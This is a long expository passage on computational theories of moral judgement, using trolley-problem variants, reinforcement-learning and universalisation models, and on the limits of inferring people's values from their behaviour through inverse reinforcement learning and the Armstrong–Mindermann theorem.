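When the passer-by throws the switch, the train turns and misses the five. It also hits the man on the side track, but the five would survive without that collision, so the harm is a side effect. Since five lives also outweigh one and there is no better option, throwing the switch is permissible. On the footbridge, the push causes the train to hit the man, and that collision stops the train. The collision is a means of saving the five, so it is an intentional battery and the exception does not apply. Even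 if the agent would be delighted for the man to survive, the battery is enough to make the act wrong.

This explains how people could follow a distinction that so few of them mentioned when Cushman and colleagues asked for their reasons. But the rules either permit an act or prohibit it, and people's judgements are less consistent. In the survey by Hauser and colleagues, a majority still judged it permissible for Ned to use a man's body to stop the train, which the rules prohibit. Mikhail's defenders can reply as linguists do, by distinguishing competence from performance. Fluent speakers garble sentences when they are tired, but they still know the grammar. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless there is some independent way to identify performance errors in moral judgement.

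Crockett (2013) also objected, in *Models of morality*, that moral grammar explains how people turn a story into a structure of acts and outcomes but lacks a biologically plausible account of how the brain assigns values to the parts of that structure and combines them into a verdict. The natural reply is that it is too early to ask for such an account. In a presentation on his theory, Mikhail (2023) quotes Marr's advice to be clear about what information a system needs to represent before drawing conclusions about its algorithms. This is a good reason to begin with the function, but it doesn't help researchers choose between algorithms that fit the function equally well.

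### Emotion and calculation

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory describes the algorithm that produces moral judgments. According to Greene, the thought of harming someone at close quarters triggers an automatic emotional aversion, while a slower, controlled process compares the number of lives lost under each option. In the trolley problem, he argues, diverting the trolley with a switch engages only the slower process, so most people approve. Pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley brings the two processes into conflict, and most people disapprove because the emotional response is stronger.

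Cushman (2013) reviews dual-process research and lists several findings that support some such division. A distracting mental task slows people's utilitarian answers but not their other answers. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps bring emotion into decisions, are more willing than others to sacrifice one person for several. Drugs that raise serotonin levels make people less willing to do so. These effects appear in cases like the footbridge but not in cases like the switch, as Greene's theory predicts.

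The findings don't establish the whole dual-process theory. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, a set of lecture notes, reduces the theory to the claim that there are at least two distinct processes, one of which demands less attention and memory. This claim predicts nothing about trolley cases unless one also assumes that the slow process produces the utilitarian answers. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this assumption in 2019 by asking people to answer immediately, under time pressure and while doing a distracting task, and then to answer again after time to think. Most people whose final answer was utilitarian had already given that answer the first time. The results are compatible with two processes, but they suggest that counting lives can be as quick and intuitive as recoiling from the idea of pushing someone.

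Cushman objects that "emotion" and "cognition" are the wrong labels. The calculating process needs feeling, because someone who works out that five is more than one has no reason to act on it unless she also cares more about five lives than about one. And the emotional process needs a good deal of information processing, because it has to detect whether the agent touches the victim and whether the harm is a means before it can respond to these features.

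### Learned values and computed outcomes

Cushman suggests distinguishing a process that assigns value to outcomes, such as a death, from one that assigns value to actions, such as pushing someone. He takes the distinction from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward and punishment.

A model-based learner builds a map of what leads to what. To choose an action, it traces the likely consequences of each option and picks the one with the best consequences. This is flexible but requires a lot of computation. A model-free learner stores only a number for each action in each situation, which it adjusts after every experience. If it expects a reward of 1.3 and gets 2.0, it raises its estimate by a fraction of the difference, perhaps to 1.5. After many repetitions, the number approximates the average result of the action, but the learner keeps no record of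 what those results were.

Experiments with rats show the difference. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in food, and return it to the lever. Under some conditions, the rat resumes pressing. The action has acquired a value of its own, which persists even though the rat no longer wants the food.

People seem to have similar attachments and aversions. In a 2012 study by Cushman and others, participants pretended to do terrible things, such as shooting an experimenter with a fake gun or smacking a plastic baby doll against a table. They knew nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted, which is a sign of aversion. When they only watched somebody else do these things, their reaction was no stronger than to harmless movements. If they had been reacting to the imagined injury, watching should have affected them too.

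Cushman thinks pushing people has acquired a negative value in the same way. Children who push others get told off and see the other child cry. Throwing a switch rarely ends badly, so it carries little negative value. Crockett independently proposed a similar theory, and describes a standard way to combine the systems, which is to add up the values each assigns to an action.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the outcome system's value is +4 for both pushing and switching, because each saves five lives and loses one, with a weight of 0.6. The learned values, with a weight of 0.4, are −10 for pushing and −2 for switching. Doing nothing scores 0.

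| | Pushing | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome value × 0.6 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| Learned value × 0.4 | −4.0 | −0.8 |
| Total | −1.6 | +1.6 |

The model predicts that a person will refuse to push but agree to switch. Because people's choices are not fully consistent, researchers usually convert such totals into probabilities with the softmax function. In its simplest form, the probability of acting is 1/(1 + e^−total), which comes to about 17 per cent for pushing and 83 per cent for switching. Realistic figures are easy to get by inventing suitable numbers, so the fit is not evidence that the model is correct. The example only shows that the standard verdicts could come from a mind with no rule against using people.

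### Three explanations of one distinction

The learned value of pushing can't be the full explanation, because people also object to using a death as a means when nobody pushes anyone. According to Cushman, the difference between means and side effects accounts for about half of the gap between people's judgments of the footbridge and switch cases.

He explains it by extending learning to mental acts. Adopting "harm a person" as a subgoal has usually turned out badly in the past, so adopting it can acquire a negative value, just as pushing can. Someone who plans to stop the train with the man's body has to adopt that subgoal, while someone who turns the train only needs the subgoal of diverting it.

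Crockett has another explanation, which she calls pruning the decision tree. She thinks people avoid following a line of thought that leads somewhere unpleasant, so they give less weight to whatever lies beyond it. Suppose saving five is worth +5, one death is worth −1, and pruning halves the weight of everything on a branch that contains a death. When the man is on a side track, his death is on its own branch, so the total is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. When the man falls through a trapdoor and the five survive only because his body stops the train, their survival is on the same branch as his death. Pruning halves both, so the total is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The trapdoor looks worse even though the same number of people live and die.

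Mikhail, Cushman and Crockett can therefore all explain why people object more to the trapdoor than to the side track, but their explanations imply different values. If Mikhail is right, the woman on the footbridge has a principle against using harm as a means. If Cushman is right, she has an aversion to planning harm, left over from experience. If Crockett is right, she may care only about how many people live, but fail to give the five their full weight because the thought of the man's death interferes. These are close to the competing descriptions that made her wonder about her values.

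### Cases that could separate the models

The standard pair of train cases can't distinguish between these theories, because Frank's push both uses the victim as a means and is a typically harmful action. Other cases have one feature without the other.

| Case | Mikhail's rules | Learned value of pushing | Learned value of planning harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a man into the train's path | Wrong | Strongly negative | Strongly negative |
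| Drop him there by opening a trapdoor with a lever | Wrong | Close to neutral | Strongly negative |
| Knock a man off a narrow bridge while running to a switch | Permissible | Strongly negative | Close to neutral |
| Turn the train towards a man on a side track | Permissible | Close to neutral | Close to neutral |

People judge the trapdoor less harshly than the push, although both use the man as a means, so Mikhail's rules can't fully explain their judgements. But the learned value of pushing can't simply add a fixed penalty either. In experiments that Greene and colleagues published in 2009, bodily force made people's judgements harsher only when the harm was intended, so they didn't judge the man running to the switch more harshly for using it.

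That leaves Mikhail's rules and the learned value of planning harm, which agree about every case in the table. Their verdicts could differ if the number of lives saved changed. In the worked example, pushing scores above zero once the net saving reaches seven lives, since 0.6 × 7 is 4.2 and the learned value subtracts only 4. The principle of double effect, as stated, forbids pushing however many people it would save, because the exception does not cover intended harm. In a 2014 study that *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* describes, Trémolière and Bonnefon varied how many people a killing would save. Time pressure made participants less utilitarian when the killing saved few people, but not at the highest ratios of people saved to people killed. This suggests that people weigh the number of people saved against their reluctance to kill. A defender of moral grammar could add a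 clause that lifts the prohibition in emergencies, but would then have to say how bad an emergency must be.

If people object to the trapdoor because of pruning, meaning that they stop thinking too soon, then making them spell out what happens to all six people before they answer should bring their judgements of the trapdoor and the side track closer together. If they object because of a principle about means, the exercise should make little difference.

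### Aversion is not condemnation

*Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) is the most detailed criticism of Cushman's theory. It points out that people have strong learned aversions to things they do not consider wrong. In Ayars's example, Sam goes to the same coffee shop every morning until an armed robber threatens to shoot the customers. He may never be able to enter a café again, but he won't think other people are wicked for going to one. The participants who hated pointing the fake gun presumably didn't think it was immoral either.

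Ayars thinks a moral judgement probably also requires the person to recognise that the act breaks a rule. If so, the woman on the footbridge condemns the push because it violates a prohibition on intentionally harming people, and her aversion gives the prohibition its force. Cushman can accept much of this and still say that learned values contribute. But, as Ayars notes, a large part of his theory's appeal was that it did not need moral rules in the mind.

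She also doubts the theory's prediction that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements. Boys push each other more than girls do and see more violence on television, so the theory implies that they should condemn the footbridge push more. But in a study of 8,778 people, men were if anything slightly more willing to sacrifice one person in such cases. She cites evidence that moral judgements differ little or not at all between cultures, even though cultures vary in how much violence people see. She also notes that children as young as three already condemn the push.

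The comparison between boys and girls is weaker than it looks. A model-free learner stores the average result of an action, not the total, so pushing people more often doesn't necessarily give pushing a worse value. Boys who push each other in play may even have more experience of pushes that ended well. Under Cushman's theory, people can also learn by watching others and from what they are told, which would reduce differences between them. The uniformity is harder to dismiss, because a 2022 study of trolley judgements in 45 countries by Bago and colleagues found the effect of bodily force in Western, Eastern and Southern groups alike. Either nearly every childhood contains enough bad experiences of pushing to produce the aversion, or the aversion depends on something that people share from birth.

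Cushman proposed a cleaner test. If people judge actions by the harm they typically cause, they should think it worse to push a man off the bridge with one's hands than with one's buttocks, even when the force is the same. Ayars objects that the second version is funny, which could affect judgements for other reasons. She prefers a result from Greene's experiments, in which people disapproved of pushing the man with a long pole just as much as pushing him by hand, though few people have ever pushed anyone with a pole. This result counts against Cushman's theory only if people don't classify using the pole simply as pushing. His theory does not specify how broadly people group actions, so he can accommodate many results by choosing the right grouping afterwards.

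### What if everyone felt free to do it?

None of these theories easily explains why many people think it is wrong not to vote. One vote almost never changes the result, staying at home is not a gruesome act, and in many places no rule forbids it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, propose that in such cases people consider what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. This differs from asking what would happen if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but letting everyone feel free to become one does no harm, because few people want to.

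The idea makes unusual predictions about what Levine and colleagues call threshold problems, in which an action is harmless until too many people do it. Suppose a lake can support seven fishermen using a powerful new hook. If three people want to use it, they can all feel free to. If ten want to, then general permission would destroy the fish, so it is wrong for even one of them to use it. In their model, the probability that someone judges the action acceptable is

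P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β)).

U(0) is how well things go if nobody acts, and U(n) is how well they go if all n interested people do. τ measures how strongly the difference between the two affects the person's judgement, and β measures her general leaning towards approval or disapproval. When letting everyone who is interested act would make things worse, U(0) is larger than U(n) and the probability falls. A person who judged only by actual results would instead compare the present situation with one in which a single extra person acts.

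To test this, the researchers described a holiday town where 20 people fish in a lake and one of them, John, would like to use the new hook. If more than seven people use it, the fish will be gone by the end of summer. In one version, none of the others is interested in catching more fish. In another, all 19 are interested but have decided against it because they worry about the lake. In both versions John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so he will do no harm by using it. The 608 participants judged this story or similar ones about activities such as picking mushrooms. 76 per cent found the action acceptable when nobody else was interested, and 44 per cent when everybody was.

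In a second experiment with 250 people, the other fishermen always refused to use the hook out of attachment to traditional methods, and the researchers varied whether widespread use would harm the fish. When it would not, 93 per cent said that John could use the hook, compared with 51 per cent when it would. Participants may have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a norm against the hook, but that would not explain the difference, because such a norm should have had the same effect in both cases.

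Another experiment tested whether participants were thinking only of what John stood to lose. This time he ran a tour boat and wanted to use a motor oil that would ruin the fishing if everyone used it, but would not hurt his business. Participants still objected more when many others were interested in using the oil. They seemed to be considering everyone who used the lake.

It is less clear that participants were imagining general permission. They may have objected to John taking advantage of other people's restraint. When nobody else wants more fish, nobody is holding back, and when the hook can't harm the fish, John doesn't depend on anyone holding back. So a dislike of free riders predicts both main results. Fifty-six per cent of participants endorsed unfairness as an explanation of why his action was wrong, while 86 per cent endorsed the explanation about everybody doing it. But choosing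 a reason from a list doesn't prove that it produced the judgement. An experiment in which the others stay away from the lake for unrelated reasons, such as an illness, might help to distinguish the two explanations.

The method is also far from universal. When Levine and colleagues asked each participant to judge John's action with different numbers of interested people, 55 per cent always found it acceptable and 18 per cent never did. Only the remaining 27 per cent changed their answers with the number, and their approval fell mostly where the model predicted. The researchers do not claim that universalisation is the only way people make moral judgements, or even the main one. MIT News reports that they found signs of it in children as young as four, which suggests that it doesn't require a philosophical education.

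### Agreements and compromises

Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Cushman have since proposed a broader theory called resource-rational contractualism. Contractualism is the philosophical view that right actions are those permitted by rules that people could reasonably agree on. Working out what everyone would agree to takes too long, so on this theory people use shortcuts and choose between them according to how much effort a decision is worth. They may follow a familiar rule, weigh the consequences, imagine what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, or imagine a quick negotiation. For example, someone who sees water pouring out of her neighbour's house while he is away may break a window to get in and turn the water off, because he would obviously agree to it even though it breaks a rule about property.

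This theory can accommodate most of the others by treating rules and outcomes as approximations to agreement. This also makes it harder to test. If any judgement could come from one shortcut or another, the theory needs to predict which shortcut a person will use. Its defenders can answer that it predicts people will switch to more laborious methods when the stakes are high and the usual rule fits the case badly.

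Ricardo Guzmán and colleagues (2022) think instead that a single system trades moral values off against each other. They noted that trolley cases permit only extreme answers, because participants must either push the man or leave him alone. So they described a war in which bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save the lives of conscripted soldiers. Participants could choose how many civilians to sacrifice, and the researchers varied how many soldiers each sacrifice would save. Many participants chose a number between the extremes, and adjusted it in a largely consistent way as the number of soldiers saved per civilian changed.

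The compromises are hard to explain with a theory in which an emotional alarm either decides the judgment or is overridden. They also rule out the simplest version of the worked example, in which each soldier saved always adds the same amount and each civilian killed always subtracts the same amount. In that version, the best choice is to bomb as much as possible or not at all. A compromise makes sense only if each further death of one kind matters more than the last, or if people value balance itself. But consistent answers don't show that there is only one system, because adding the outputs of two systems could also produce them, as long as their values curve in the right way. People may also choose near the middle of a scale because it feels safe, although that alone would not explain why they responded sensibly to the changing trade-off.

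### How people might acquire the process

A theory of learning can explain why people have the mental processes that produce their moral intuitions. Railton (2016) attributes part of the interest in moral learning to the transformation of learning theory over the previous two decades. Much of the newer work is Bayesian. It treats a child as considering several hypotheses about morality and becoming more confident in those that best predict what she observes.

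Shaun Nichols, in *Rational Rules* (2021), uses this idea to explain how children could learn that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Suppose a child wonders whether a rule forbids only breaking things or also forbids letting them break, and that the narrow rule covers 10 sorts of conduct and the broad one 30. If adults' rebukes are a random sample of what the rule forbids, each rebuke for breaking something has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/30 under the broad one. After five such rebukes, the evidence favours the narrow rule by 243 to 1 (3⁵). The child concludes that letting things break is allowed, without being told so and without an innate moral principle.

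Nichols's argument is a good answer to the claim that children couldn't learn such subtle rules. It assumes that the child already distinguishes between doing and allowing, and between intended and unintended effects, but she needs those distinctions to understand people in general. It also assumes that the violations she sees rebuked are a representative sample of those her parents' rule covers, which is more doubtful. Parents may rebuke a child for breaking a vase, and not for failing to catch one, because the failure is harder to notice. The child would then have reasoned well from a biased sample and learned a narrower rule than her parents hold.

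*Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how people learn how much to care about one another. A learner sees how a few people trade off the interests of friends, relatives and strangers, and infers the weight that each gives to the others' welfare. She also infers general principles behind those weights, such as favouring relatives, which she can apply to people she has never met. She then adjusts her own weights to fit her attachments and the weights of people she values. In simulations, the model produced a wide-ranging morality from a little evidence, which shows how children could learn morality but not that they do learn it this way. Because the model concerns whose welfare counts, it does not explain why people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently.

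Learning of this kind needs a starting point. A child who learns from another child's tears must already find the tears unpleasant. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that human morality is rooted in innate social drives. On his account, genes largely specify circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that make it rewarding to be admired and painful to see a friend suffer. Much of the rest of the brain then learns from these rewards over a lifetime. The proposal could explain why people with different upbringings recoil from pushing someone in front of a train. But much of it remains a sketch, and many steps separate a circuit that responds to a friend's pain from a moral judgment about such a case.

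### Which parts are values and which are mistakes

If neuroscientists confirmed the worked example, including every number, they could predict what the woman on the footbridge would say about any train case. She could still ask whether the −10 for pushing is one of her values or a mistake that keeps her from acting on them, because nothing in the model indicates which it is.

Some mistaken moral intuitions are easy to detect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that will kill 600 people. When participants were told that one programme would save 200 people for certain and another had a one-third chance of saving all 600, they preferred the certain option by about three to one. When the same certain option was described as letting 400 people die, most chose the gamble. Only the wording had changed, so at least one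 of these reactions must be mistaken. But the experiment doesn't show which one, or how much risk the participants really wanted to take with people's lives.

(The encyclopedia also reports that people condemn others more harshly when they sit at a dirty table. A 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that such effects of disgust were very small, and possibly not there at all once they allowed for unpublished results.)

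Some theorists treat ordinary moral rules as heuristics, shortcuts that usually work but sometimes go wrong. A person who assumes that the largest of several objects is the heaviest is using a heuristic, and she can check it by weighing the objects. "Do no harm" might be a heuristic for producing good outcomes that fails in the footbridge case, but there is no comparable way to check it. Someone who says the rule fails there is assuming that its purpose is to produce good outcomes. If not harming people is valuable in itself, the rule has not failed.

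The comparison with the rat has the same gap. A rat that keeps pressing the lever after a large meal seems to be making a mistake because people assume it pressed the lever to get food. The woman's reluctance to push someone to save five lives resembles the rat's habit if she only ever objected to pushing people because they get hurt, but not if she objects to treating people that way whatever the result. Cushman's theory describes how she acquired the reluctance, but she could have acquired a genuine commitment in the same way, just as people learn to love their friends through repeated rewards.

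Competence and performance are no easier to separate. A speaker who sees a transcript of her garbled sentence usually agrees that she misspoke, so a linguist can use her reaction to decide what counts as an error. Many participants in the study by Cushman and colleagues similarly disowned the effect of physical contact on their judgements, which is some reason to consider it a mistake by their own standards. But the woman on the footbridge would disown her refusal if she thought about it while committed to utilitarianism, and might endorse it a year later if she gave up the theory. To use her reaction as the test, somebody would have to decide which occasion counts, and the model of her judgements does not specify which. A formal proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann confirms that observing more of her behaviour would not settle this either.

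Learning what produced her refusal can still change her mind. If it came entirely from pruning, so that she had barely considered the five people on the track, she would probably want to think again. If it came from a drive to be admired, she might be embarrassed and discount it, or she might decide that being someone others can trust not to push them off a bridge is worth valuing.

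## Inferring values from behaviour

Economists have traditionally tried to learn what people value from what they choose, and left mental processes to psychologists. If a woman buys coffee when she could have had tea for the same price, they conclude that she prefers coffee. They call this revealed preference. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, so that economists would not have to mention mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his approach was very influential, but most economists have not gone that far and now tend to think of preferences as psychological.

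If preferences are in the mind, choices are only evidence of them. In de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), a shopper called Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. This is Aird's curve-fitting problem, and to solve it an observer has to make assumptions about what Ben believes and how he chooses. Hausman (2012) criticises economists who treat preference and choice as the same thing, and Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024) argues that recent philosophical defences of revealed preference fail.

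### From choices to numbers

Computer scientists have a formal version of this task, called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and the machine learns how to behave to get high numbers. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees an agent's behaviour, assumes something about how the agent chooses, and infers the reward function.

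In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They assumed that the agent behaved optimally, described all the reward functions that would make its behaviour optimal, and gave three algorithms for inferring one. There is always more than one such function. For example, a function that gives zero reward to everything makes any behaviour optimal, because every choice earns the same reward.

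People do not behave optimally, so later researchers usually assume that they choose noisily. The standard formula for a choice between A and B is a form of the softmax function from the footbridge example:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A, u(A) and u(B) are the values she gives to the two options, and exp is the exponential function. β measures how reliably her choices follow her values. If β is zero, she is equally likely to choose either option. If it is large, she nearly always chooses the one she values more, and if it is negative, she tends to choose the one she values less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the formula back to Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on choice.

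### Four people who keep 73 per cent of their promises

Suppose Ines often has to choose between keeping a promise to a friend and helping a larger number of strangers, and she keeps the promise 73 per cent of the time. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. According to the formula, β times the difference in value equals this logarithm, so it is also about 1. People with very different values could fit this result, especially if a habit can add to the total.

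| What Ines might be like | Value of promise minus value of helping | β | Habit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values the promise more, chooses noisily | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Values the promise slightly more, chooses reliably | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Values helping more, tends to choose what she values less | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Values helping more, has a habit of keeping promises | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

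The first two rows hardly conflict. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that rescaling someone's values can be undetectable from her choices if the noise in them changes to match. Ines values the promise more in both rows, and an observer needs to know which row is right only to compare the strength of her values with somebody else's.

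The third row is strange, but the fourth could describe many people. Ines may have grown up in a family that never cancelled on anyone, and now keeps promises automatically although she thinks the strangers matter more. Watching her for longer would not show which row is right, because every row predicts the same 73 per cent. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves this for a model in which the logarithm of the odds of a choice is a default tendency plus β times the difference in value. In that model, any values fit the choices perfectly under some set of defaults. The model does not allow β to be negative, which excludes the third row but not the fourth.

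Varying the number of strangers would show an observer how quickly Ines's choices respond to that number, but not how much she values keeping a promise relative to helping them. Suppose the 73 per cent applies when she could help ten strangers, and the total falls by 0.2 for each further stranger. It reaches zero at 15, where she is equally likely to do either. If she has no habit, she values keeping a promise as much as helping 15 people. But if a habit is adding 2, the total without it would be −1 at ten strangers and zero at five, so she values keeping a promise only as much as helping five.

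In Xing's model, β represents attention, and it may differ from one pair of options to another. If a person chooses two options equally often, she could value them equally or she could have missed an important difference. Uneven attention can also make an observer infer the wrong ranking. Suppose someone values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, but the difference between B and C is much easier to see than the others. She slightly favours A over B and A over C, and she favours B over C five times as strongly. If an observer sees each pair equally often and assumes that β is the same for all of them, the best-fitting scale puts B above A, although she chooses A over B more often than not.

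Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, 31,854 times in all. A single choice revealed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was. But people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore provide evidence that the choices alone do not. It is uncertain whether this would work for values, because the experiment tested perception, and because someone who overlooks an important difference may hesitate as long as someone who finds the options equal.

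### Journeys, beliefs and patience

Most of what people do consists of sequences of actions, which are ambiguous in a further way. If Ines crosses town to sit with a friend in hospital, she may value being at the bedside. But suppose every place in town has an arbitrary number, and at each step she also gains or loses the difference between the numbers of the place she leaves and the place she enters. These differences add up to the same total on every route from her house to the hospital, so her best route does not change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general theorem that, even if the observer knows how her actions affect the world and how much she discounts the future, her behaviour identifies her reward function only up to additions of this kind.

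Often the observer does not know the person's beliefs or how much they discount the future either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choice probabilities cannot by themselves determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting together. Ines might keep her promises because she thinks that most help never reaches the strangers, or because the strangers would not benefit for ten years. If an observer already knows what someone wants, they can use that person's choices to infer beliefs instead. A tennis player serving presumably wants to win the game, so her choice of serves is evidence of what she believes about her chances.

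### Why simplicity does not help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed how far the ambiguity goes. They supposed that an observer knows everything about a person's behaviour, including what she would do in situations that never arise. They then divided the source of that behaviour into her reward function and her planner. The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all her biases and errors. A planner and a reward function fit her if together they produce exactly this behaviour.

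Ines could be fully rational. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward. She would then value keeping her promises exactly when she keeps them, and breaking them the rest of the time. She could also be fully anti-rational, with a reward function that gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and a planner that picks the action with the lowest reward. Or she could be indifferent to everything, with a planner that produces her behaviour whatever her reward function is.

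A planner that ignores the reward function can be paired with any values and still produce the same behaviour. Ines's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving promises, hating them or caring about something unrelated, such as stamps. So behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Seeing her in more environments would not help, because all these pairs of planner and values already fit what she would do in any environment.

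Scientists also have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer simpler ones. For example, a theory of gravity would fit past observations equally well if it added that gravity will stop next Tuesday, but scientists would reject the needless addition. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this preference, often called Occam's razor, would also let the observer identify the right pair. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

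1. Any pair that fits Ines can be used to compute her behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function. So its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour.
2. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs need only the program for her behaviour and a few extra lines, such as "give 1 if this is what she would do" and "pick the highest".
3. So these pairs are among the simplest that fit.

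A sensible account of Ines would also have to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers change what people are willing to pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences for every bias and every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it would therefore be more complex than the three simple pairs.

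Even if the conjecture were false, the observer could not use simplicity to determine whether Ines wants to keep her promises or break them. The sensible account has two parts, what she wants and how she pursues it. If both are reversed, she wants the opposite of what she really wants but pursues it so badly that she behaves in exactly the same way. The reversed account takes only a little more code to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that measuring complexity differently, for instance by counting running time as well as length, does not solve the problem.

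Nobody seriously believes that Ines is trying to fail, but the habit in the fourth row is a serious possibility, so the problem goes beyond ordinary scepticism. An observer who prefers the simplest account will choose the first row, which leaves the habit out, even if Ines has the habit. Such observers will tend to mistake people's errors for their values.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns only what an observer can infer from behaviour without further assumptions, so Ines may still have values, and one pair may still be the true one. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which the extra lines are short. One could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single digit, but only someone who already knew that account would have a reason to choose that language.

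The observer in the theorem also never looks at how Ines arrives at her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand and can call or fold. She calls. If she wants to win Bob's money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has judged from his confident manner that she will probably lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but an observer who could follow her reasoning would see whether she was considering the cards or Bob's behaviour.

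With a real brain, the observer would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, and this requires further assumptions. Even someone who knew how Ines reached her decisions might be unsure which steps expressed her values, and the same problem arises with the models of the footbridge judgement.

People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions could not have come from observation alone. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, researchers could try to identify the assumptions and give them to the observer inferring a person's values.

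### Adding assumptions

The least ambitious approach is to assume that people are mostly rational and add the biases that psychologists have found. For example, many people give extra weight to whatever happens soon, so an observer need not conclude that Aird's last-minute student values stress. But the list of biases may be wrong or incomplete, and inferences about values can go wrong if the model of how people choose is false. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes this problem from ambiguity, where several reward functions fit the behaviour under a given model.

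Skalse and Abate think nobody will ever have a completely accurate model of how people choose, except perhaps in very narrow domains. So they ask how wrong a model can be before it leads to wrong conclusions about values. In experiments they cite, false models caused large errors in the inferred reward function, but the errors shrank as the models improved. That is encouraging, but researchers can measure such errors only when they already know the true reward function, so Ines's observers could not tell how far off they were.

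Stuart Armstrong has proposed a more ambitious approach. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which researchers build in the assumptions and a machine does most of the inferring. The machine starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences, roughly the comparisons people make in their heads when they imagine situations that differ in a few respects. For example, Ines might imagine a friend waiting alone in a restaurant and judge this worse than arriving on time. The machine also uses preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be less easily moved by guilt, and combines all of these into a single utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes.

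The aim is to keep one preference from overriding the rest. A machine that had learned only that people want to avoid pain might end friendship, because friends sometimes hurt each other. Almost nobody who imagined the resulting loneliness would prefer it, and the machine is supposed to account for this.

This approach could help with the habit. Suppose Ines says that she keeps her promises only because she can't bear to make the phone call, and that she wishes she spent more time on the strangers. The fourth row then looks better than the first. But her answers are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them too. An anti-rational Ines would say the opposite of whatever it would serve her to say. To use her answers, observers must assume that she usually means what she says and has some insight into herself. This assumption is reasonable but needs limits, since the shoppers who denied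 that the position of the stockings had influenced their choice were also sincere.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves caution that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions. They also cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices between gambles were rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. As with the woman on the footbridge, somebody has to decide which of a person's conflicting judgements to count as their values.

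Armstrong's agenda is also still a sketch. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies it to a simple imaginary agent whose preferences are partly contradictory and partly under-defined. After working through the example, Armstrong thought there might be a cleaner way to combine these preferences. Someone with contradictory preferences does not yet have the consistent ranking that the procedure produces, so a description of the contradiction would be a more accurate account of what she values now.

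### Using some values to infer others

De Font-Reaulx starts from a different difficulty. People care about many things their behaviour never reveals. For instance, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had a chance to run away from one. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, shares this preference, because a scorpion threatens things nearly everyone wants, such as staying healthy.

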